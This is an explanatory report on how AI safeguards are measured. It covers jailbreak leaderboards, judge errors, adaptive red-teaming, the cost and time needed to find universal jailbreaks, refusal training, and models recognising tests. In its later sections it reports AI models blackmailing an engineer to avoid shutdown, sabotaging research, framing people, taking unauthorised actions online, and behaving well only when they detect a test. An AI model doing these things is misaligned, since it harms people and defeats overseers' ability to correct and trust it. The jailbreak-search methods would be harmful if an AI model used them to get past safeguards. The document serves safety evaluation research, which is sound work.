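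A comparison between models can be unfair even when the same judge grades them all, because the judge may make different errors on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge grades 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the measured success rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge more often counts failed attacks as successes on the first. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method.

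### Before and after mitigation

A failure rate of 2% means little without knowing how often the same attacks succeed with the safeguard off. If that rate is 80%, the safeguard has prevented nearly all the failures. If it is 3%, the safeguard has done very little, and the low failure rate mostly reflects the underlying model.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should report test results from both before and after mitigation. Tests before mitigation show how dangerous the model would be if somebody got past the safeguards or stole it, and tests afterwards show whether the safeguards work. Most companies at the time reported only one of the two.

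Bowen and colleagues compared four long-outdated models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% right. GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. The compliance rates alone would not have shown that o1 would have been much more dangerous than Gemini if their safeguards had failed.

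MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures its baseline with the safeguards on and no attack. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines a "Resilience Gap" as the difference between a model's safety score under normal conditions and its score under jailbreak attacks. Testers run an established safety benchmark, then apply a standard set of attacks to the same model, and use the same judge for both stages. In the trial version, 0.5, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade.

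The gap can mislead unless it is reported with the two scores. A model that falls from 95% to 75% has a gap of 20 points, while one that falls from 40% to 35% has a gap of only 5 points but is much worse. The shared judge helps, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks produce confused answers that judges mistake for compliance. If the judge raises more false alarms under attack, part of the measured gap is judge error. The gap also can't show how much a safeguard contributes, because the test never turns the safeguard off.

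### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the most detailed public comparison of companies' safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It tested four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers attacked each model through its developer's programming interface, so the results reflect any filters the company runs there.

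They wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half are technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and two outside specialists reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful. The four models classified nearly all of the goals as harmful when asked, which largely avoids the problem with the dating-app question.

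For the attacks, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, that people can combine in over 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker built 500 more by hand. Testing all 1,500 on every goal would have cost too much, so the team screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each variant faced 8 goals in the domain and had to succeed on at least half.
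2. Survivors faced 24 new goals and again had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining variants faced all 72 goals. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

An answer counted as a success only if automated judges found that it complied, was relevant and contained enough items from a checklist of harmful content. In a separate test without any jailbreak, the team sent each goal ten times and counted it as answered if at least one answer passed.

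| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants | Average cost of finding one by random search | Goals answered without a jailbreak, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | 0 |

Gemini looks as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol when neither is jailbroken. The difference appears only under attack, which is a good reason to test models both with and without jailbreaks. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Expert-built variants did best in the domains where random variants already did well, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

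### What 63 and zero out of 1,000 can show

The 1,000 random variants are a sample from a much larger pool, so chance affects the count. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval for Grok 4.5, with 63 in 1,000, runs from about 5.0% to 8.0%. The interval for Gemini, with 18 in 1,000, runs from about 1.1% to 2.8%. Because the intervals don't overlap, random sampling variation is a poor explanation for the difference between the two models.

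If none of 1,000 combinations drawn at random from the pool works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound comes from the chance of drawing 1,000 failures in a row, which is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ if a share *p* of the pool works, and which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

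The bound also applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques, and other attacks can succeed far more often. The random results alone would have put Grok 4.5's rate at 8.0% or less, yet 77% of the expert-built variants worked on the same model with the same ingredients. For Fable 5 and Sol, the expert also found nothing in 500 tries, which is reassuring. But one person chose those 500 by hand, so they are not a random sample, and the 0.6% that the rule of three would give for them has no clear meaning. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which they consider especially effective against the strongest safeguards, and testing more random variants would not put a bound on how often those attacks succeed.

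FAR.AI's zero also covers only the repaired version of Fable 5. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks after its return in July. By then, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak behind the export controls, so the zero doesn't conflict with that earlier jailbreak.

### From a failure rate to a cost

An attacker who tries random variants one at a time will need 1/*p* of them on average to find a universal jailbreak, which is about 16 for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini. In its simplest form, the expected cost is

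price per attempt × attempts per variant × 1/*p*

The attacker can save money by screening variants first. Timm and colleagues assume 8 attempts on every variant, and 95 more on those that pass, to be confident that a jailbreak is reliable. If a tenth of variants pass the screen and each attempt costs 10 cents (both numbers are invented), the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per variant on average and spends about $28 to break Grok. Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts on every variant and spend about $163.

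The averages of $58 and $278 are the team's total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The team's fuller model of an attacker's search also raises the cost when many successful variants are near-copies, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks. With this search model, breaking Grok costs $102 to $206 and breaking Gemini costs $307 to $581, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where neither system had a universal jailbreak.

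The two methods agree on which model is cheaper to break but not on Grok's weakest domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, identifies cyber as the weakest, at $24. Under the search model, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies. The ranking of models looks more dependable than any single dollar figure.

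Timm and colleagues had no successes against Fable 5 and Sol, so their cost formula would have divided by zero. They substituted the rule-of-three bound to get "over $14,000", which they describe as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. The figure is actually a lower bound on the average cost. If 0.3% of variants worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, at well under the average cost. The search model gives the same $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, so the figure reflects the size of the experiment more than the strength of any safeguard.

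Cost is still a useful measure of robustness, because people can compare it with what an attacker might spend. A cost of $58 would deter few terrorists. But this estimate counts only what the attacker pays to use the model, leaving out labour and the risk of a ban, and it assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The estimate would also fall if a company halved its prices, even though the safeguard had not changed.

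### Judge errors and other limits

Members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automated judges. After a review, the judges' combined verdict agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real successes. The review covered only cases where person and judge disagreed, so it could lower the error rates but not raise them. (Before it, the judges appeared to miss 28.5%.)

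If judges miss some successes, a jailbreak that worked on every goal would score, on average, only the share of successes they catch.

| Domain | Real successes missed | False alarms | Average score of a jailbreak that always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 89% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 81% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 77% |
| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | 73% |
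| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | 67% |

A perfect jailbreak in biology would therefore usually miss the 75% threshold. The error rates can't be this high for every attack, because the expert-built variants produced 10 universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3, and random search found some for explosives. The biology estimate also comes from only 60 real successes, with an interval from 23% to 46%. The team chose the answers partly by the judges' own verdicts, so the rates may not hold for a different mix of answers. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. Better protection probably explains part of that lack. Without any jailbreak, Gemini's interface rejected 97.2% of the technical biology requests before the model answered, and none of the technical cyber requests.

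Timm and colleagues say that missed successes don't change how the models compare. But they could measure the judges' miss rate only for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, because their reviewed labels contain no real jailbreak among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Even so, errors of this size are very unlikely to account for a difference between 385 and zero. F5, a security vendor with its own index, also ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest in August (*capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

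To decide whether an attempt succeeded, the judges checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped anybody cause harm. The specialists who reviewed the chemical and explosives goals disagreed about some of them, because similar information can have legitimate uses. All the tests used chat requests, so they don't cover models working as agents.

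On the four-step scale, the evidence that Grok 4.5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards could fail against public, low-effort techniques in July 2026 is rated high, because confirmed failures are enough to support that claim. The evidence that Fable 5's and Sol's safeguards resist attackers using such techniques is rated low, because the attacks didn't adapt and the team had no comparison with the safeguards off. The same evidence is rated very low for a claim about skilled attackers with months to work.

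### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get harmful help from a model in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that failing is inexcusable, since other companies already use publicly described defences that prevent it. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, as the launch statement acknowledges.

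*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models to examine more closely. The second use seems safer, because a purchasing rule would give developers a reason to train specifically against the listed techniques. Their models could then pass without becoming much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI has held back some attacks and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help if the revisions keep up with developers.

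## Tests against attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attackers adjust to what they know or learn about the defence. The type of test can determine the result. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attack variants on GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which adjusted to the model's responses, and found no universal jailbreak. That same month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who did adjust, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round so far, often within hours. The comparison isn't clean, since AISI's testers had inside information and OpenAI kept changing the system between rounds, but readers could not have inferred AISI's findings from FAR.AI's result alone.

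### Why passing a static test is weak evidence

Test results can mislead if the developer built the defence around the attacks in the test. A filter trained on a public list of jailbreaks will do well on that list. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that this matters more in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A photo classifier that has partly memorised its examples may still be useful on ordinary photos, but attackers look for whatever the examples left out.

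Real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, both models blocked nearly all the fixed attacks, and attacks that adapted caused most of the remaining failures.

Static tests can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over older ones. In OpenAI's static jailbreak tests on high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol only 5.8%, an even wider gap than on cyberattacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that AI attackers wrote these prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to do badly. The gap is weak evidence of how Astra would do against attacks written to beat it.

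Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. OpenAI also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt they are allowed. Astra beat its predecessors on this test too, so the improvement is probably real, even if the static test's figures exaggerate it.

### What makes a test adaptive

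How adaptive a test is depends on the attackers' knowledge, skill, time and computing power, what feedback they get, and how many attempts they can make.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can see a model's inner workings, those who can see its outputs and the numerical scores behind them, and those who can see only the final answer. At all three levels of access, security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence is designed, a principle that dates from 1883.

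AISI's testers came fairly close to that standard with GPT-5.6. They had the exact wording of the policies that the safeguards enforce, could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that reviews conversations, and immediately saw how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. For earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had also switched off selected mitigations so that AISI could test the parts separately. Ordinary users get none of this, so an outsider might have needed much longer to defeat a safeguard that failed under these conditions.

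How much computing power the attackers in a test should have is more debatable. Nasr and colleagues give theirs plenty, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how much computing power it takes to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary commercial hardware could overcome it in a day. That standard is sensible for a claim that a defence stops intelligence services, but too strict for a claim that it stops lone amateurs.

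### Defences that failed when retested

Researchers first learned these lessons from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. By 2014 they knew that small, deliberate changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Many groups published defences with good test results, but Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that had appeared at top conferences. In 2017, for example, Carlini and a colleague got past ten methods for detecting altered pictures.

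In guidelines published in 2019, researchers in the field recommended that anyone proposing a defence state exactly which attackers it should stop, then try to break it with attacks designed for it. They also recommended checking that an attack succeeds more often when the attacker can alter the picture more. If it doesn't, the attack is probably faulty, and its failure isn't evidence that the defence works.

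Nasr and colleagues complain that research on language models has mostly ignored this experience. Their team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, two universities and a few other organisations. In October 2025 they reported retesting 12 published defences and achieving attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12. Most of the defences originally had near-zero reported failure rates.

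These were largely research defences, and the team tested each one separately. The result therefore doesn't measure today's full production systems, which combine several safeguards and can ban users who keep attacking. It is better evidence that the near-zero failure rates in the original tests were almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker would achieve.

### How long AISI's experts need

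AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Most of the published figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that month by AISI's red-team lead (Davies, 2025). OpenAI's system card and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* contain figures for 2026.

| System | Type of request | Time to a universal jailbreak | Reported by |
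|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours | OpenAI |

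The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the rise from minutes to hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which suggests a general trend. AISI found much less progress at some companies, outside biology, and in open-weight models, where users can remove many safeguards. Davies reports that recent models from different companies took anywhere from about half an hour to five hours. AISI and Davies attribute the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public contest, the models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

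The 40-fold figure also compares just two searches, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose the testers have the same chance of success in every minute. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that one search lasts at least *r* times as long as the other is

2 / (1 + *r*)

For *r* = 40 this is about 5%, so the improvement is probably real. But its size is very uncertain, because under the same assumption the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to over 1,500. Experts' search times are probably less erratic than the assumption implies. The second system also required a new jailbreak, while a publicly known weakness was enough for the first, which is further evidence of progress.

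The 2026 figures don't necessarily mean that progress has stopped. They concern cyberattacks, whereas biology was among the best-defended areas in 2025. The testers have also improved. Davies, who calls time a "pretty rough metric", says that whenever developers made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. Six hours in 2026 could therefore reflect a stronger safeguard than seven hours in 2025. AISI could check by having its current team attack an older system with its current tools.

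### Testing after a repair

Developers usually repair a safeguard after someone jailbreaks it, so the original test may not show how strong the repaired version is. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but according to The Decoder, AISI could not verify the final version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI still expects further testing to find similar ones.

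OpenAI's own search for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 shows how an adaptive test can turn into a static one. The best universal jailbreak it found solved 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off, and 10% with the safeguards running. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%. The 10% came from a search for ways to beat the safeguards, while the 0% came from replaying an attack that OpenAI had already responded to. The 0% is therefore good evidence that the strengthened safeguards stop that attack, but weak evidence that they would stop a new one.

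### What effort adds to pass or fail

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. All of them would therefore have failed a pass-or-fail test, but how much effort it takes to break a safeguard matters. A safeguard that can be broken in ten minutes with a public jailbreak will stop few people who can search the internet, while one that takes an expert seven hours and a new idea to break will stop most people. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

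Measuring the effort an attack takes also comes closer to testing what developers now claim. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. A test that measures only whether the safeguard failed can't support or refute a claim about effort.

But the hours in these tests measure only how long the first discovery takes. If the finder shares a universal jailbreak, the next attacker may need minutes. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break therefore gives much more protection when the developer can notice the jailbreak and repair the safeguard quickly, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

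Hours of computing and hours of expert work aren't interchangeable either. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. AISI's experts still found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked on long cyber tasks. Converting effort into dollars, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does, makes results easier to compare but doesn't solve this problem, because experts may find weaknesses that an automated search with the same budget would miss.

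### When a failed search is reassuring

No test can prove that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues say that testers should try as hard as possible to break it. If they fail, how much confidence that justifies depends on how likely they were to find a weakness if one existed.

Let *w* be the chance, before the test, that the safeguard has a serious weakness, and *d* the chance that these testers would find it if it exists. After a failed search, the chance that the weakness exists is

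*w*(1 − *d*) / [*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)]

Suppose *w*, the probability before testing that a weakness exists, is 50%. If the testers would find a weakness nine times out of ten but find none, the probability that one exists falls to about 9%. If they would find it only one time in five, the probability is still about 44%, however many hours they worked.

Nobody knows *d* exactly, but one fact that helps in judging it is whether the same testers have broken similar systems. FAR.AI's expert easily broke Grok 4.5, which shows skill, but found nothing on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks for that model before launch. Success against a weak system is only limited evidence that an attacker could break a strong one.

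Total hours can also mislead. The 1,000 hours that bug bounty participants spent on Claude Fable 5 could be 20 people working 50 hours each or 500 people working two. In the second case, many may have tried the same obvious ideas. CybersecAsia reports that researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak behind the export controls shortly after launch. Anthropic called that jailbreak narrow, so it doesn't contradict the bounty's result, which was about universal jailbreaks, but it shows that a long search for one kind of failure can miss others.

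Astra's tests show why it helps to have several teams. Four private organisations were told which safeguards had blocked them, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search, which could also use the model's reasoning and internal policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. These jailbreaks may not have met the criteria set for the outside teams. Even so, the outside teams' results alone would have been too reassuring, especially as OpenAI's account of their work doesn't give the number of testers or hours.

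### When AI systems do the attacking

Much of this testing is now automated. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team using software to send a model thousands of prompts. An expert can therefore make far more attempts in an hour than before.

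Computing time isn't a stable unit either. OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing of Astra and over 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but these figures don't show which model faced the harder test. The Astra figure leaves out the computing that the attackers used, and OpenAI says that its newer attackers achieve more with the same amount of computing.

Real attackers also benefit from automation. AISI based its expectation about novices on tests in which experts did much of the work. If novices can run an automated attacker, their success depends less on skill and more on budget. A 2025 result of seven expert hours may therefore become weaker evidence each year, even if the safeguard stays the same.

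A model trained against an automated attacker should be expected to resist it better than it resists other attackers, so testing with the same attacker can overstate the model's robustness. OpenAI both trains and tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI attacker it built. Astra's defence succeeded 99.79% of the time against GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, which hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. At that average rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. On a separate set of 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%. The scenarios differ, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the whole gap. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some attackers out of training, as OpenAI did for its jailbreak tests, and by continuing to use human testers.

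## Refusal training

Refusal training in general, like training against a single automated attacker, prepares a model for a limited set of cases. A developer can train a model on many thousands of harmful requests, but users will send different ones. The training helps only if the model generalises, meaning that it applies what it learned to new cases. The main uncertainty about refusal training is how far models do this.

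### How developers teach a model to refuse

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add this tendency with three methods, which they usually combine.

In the simplest method, the developer collects harmful requests, writes or generates a good reply to each, and trains the model to produce those replies. The developer also includes harmless requests on the same subjects with helpful replies, because a model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse every question about, say, poisons. The developer expects the model to refuse requests that resemble the harmful examples, but can't directly control whether the model learns to recognize their topic, their wording or the intent behind them.

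In another method, based on rewards, the model writes several answers to a request, people rate them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Usually the developer also trains a second model to predict the ratings, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. The training should generalise to any request for which the ratings are sensible, but Bengio and colleagues warn that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. In a variant called adversarial training, the developer creates attacks and trains the model to refuse those too.

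The third method trains the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The developer shows a model the policy, has it work out how the policy applies to each request, and keeps the answers that comply. The developer then trains the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers with the policy text removed, so that the model has to recall the policy. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. A model that has learned a rule and the reasons for it should, in theory, handle cases unlike any of its training examples.

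### Results on direct requests

The best recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model in September. Anthropic sent its models harmful requests in 16 policy areas and measured the share of answers that did not help with the harm. It also sent harmless requests on the same subjects and counted how many the models refused (over-refusals). It ran both tests without its production filters, with and without the system prompt, the instructions that Claude.ai gives the model before every conversation.

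| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests, no system prompt | Same, on Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Same, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

These are good results, since none of the models gets its high score by refusing everything. But only the figures without a system prompt show what training achieves by itself. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt cut unsafe answers from 5.3% to 0.5%. Companies that build their own products on the model don't get that prompt and would have to write something similar themselves. Anthropic had relied on the same remedy in June, when it reported that updates to the system prompt had largely dealt with Fable 5's weaknesses on self-harm and child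 safety.

The 5.3% probably overstates the danger. Anthropic grades strictly, and most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to give a dose but explained how to inject more safely, which some public health workers would consider the right answer. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, also reports that the model gave safe answers on this test slightly less often than its predecessor, again mainly because of questions about drugs.

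The table has no row for a model without refusal training, so readers can't work out how many of the safe answers are due to the training. Anthropic used such a model, a "helpful-only" variant with reduced training against harm, in a different test. The variant scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 for carrying out two simulated political influence campaigns, while the fully trained model refused both. The effect is large, but the test covered only two tasks, both obvious violations of Anthropic's rules.

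### Where the evidence is thinner

Models do worse in long conversations. To test these, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations about child safety and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm, compared with over 99% on single requests in both areas. (On Claude.ai the figures rose to 100% and 94%.)

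The extra chances to fail in a longer conversation can't easily explain the gap. The model failed on 0.7% of single requests about self-harm. At that rate, if failures were independent, a conversation would need about 73 messages to have a 40% chance of at least one failure. The two tests are graded differently, which may account for part of the gap. Reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

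Agent tasks are another weak area. Anthropic gave its models 61 malicious requests, ten times each, in its programming tool Claude Code. The model behind Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of them and helped with 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate security requests. Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of legitimate help and the lowest refusal rate of the models compared. Agent tasks therefore still show a trade-off between refusing and helping, though it has nearly disappeared from the test of direct requests. When the model could operate a computer, it refused about six in seven of 112 harmful tasks.

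Part of the reason may be the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its training against harm used ordinary chats without tools. When the team later added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed to the same requests, behaviour on agent tests improved faster.

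The evidence on other languages is hard to interpret because Anthropic pools its results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If Fable 5.1 gave safe answers 96% of the time in six of them and 87% in the seventh, the average would still be about 94.7%. The pooled figure is also very weak evidence of how safely the model answers in Swahili or Bengali, since neither is in the pool.

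For open-weight models the problem is more basic, since anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals with further training.

### Training on reasons and training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* is the most informative public experiment on generalisation. It began with the finding that Claude 4 models, in fictional scenarios, sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Nobody in these scenarios asks for the harm, so the experiment isn't strictly about refusing requests. But it tests the same hope, that a model taught to decline some harmful acts will decline others.

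Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it then chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They report the amount of data in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI declines the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
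| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but training on them barely helped. The third row used similar situations with fuller answers. The team gave a model instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight while it wrote these answers, then deleted the instructions before training. Since both sets showed the right behaviour, the drop from 15% to 3% is fairly good evidence that explanations matter.

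The advice data worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the AI in it never faces a dilemma itself or takes any action. It also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where training on test-like cases did not help. Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

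The advice format wasn't enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the careful answers, but it is harder to say whether they helped because they gave reasons or because they were better in some other way.

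A second set of experiments used documents instead of conversations. Training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on first. Examples of good behaviour therefore seem to leave much of what a model learns undetermined.

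### Evidence that generalisation is poor

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result from a similar method. A model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The documents, model and tests all differed from Anthropic's, so both findings can be right. Together they suggest that the method's results depend heavily on details nobody yet understands.

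In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, gave a gloomy general assessment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. (Alignment training is the wider effort to give a model the values its developer wants, and includes refusal training.)

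This contradicts Kutasov and colleagues less than it seems to. They also found that the obvious kind of training generalised badly, but they then found a kind that did better on the tests they had. Events since May favour the gloomier view, however. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, which presumably includes Claude Mythos 5. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately run without cyber safeguards, but attributes this incident and three earlier ones partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The blackmail scenarios had exposed similar faults.

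Bad behaviour that a model learns on one task can carry over to others. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

All these figures come from tests of model behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The best-known case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same case, attributes the drop to the model realising when it was being tested. Its training on test-like dilemmas may have contributed, because such training could teach a model to spot staged dilemmas as well as to behave well in them.

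Test results can become badly misleading if a model often recognises that it is being tested, though occasional recognition has little effect. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, while the rate in real use is 5%. Running more tests of the same kind will make testers more confident in the 0.5% figure without correcting it.

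Anthropic's interpretability team tried to get round this by altering Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. If misbehaviour then rises, the model had probably been behaving better partly because it recognised the test. Checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is easier but may be getting less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

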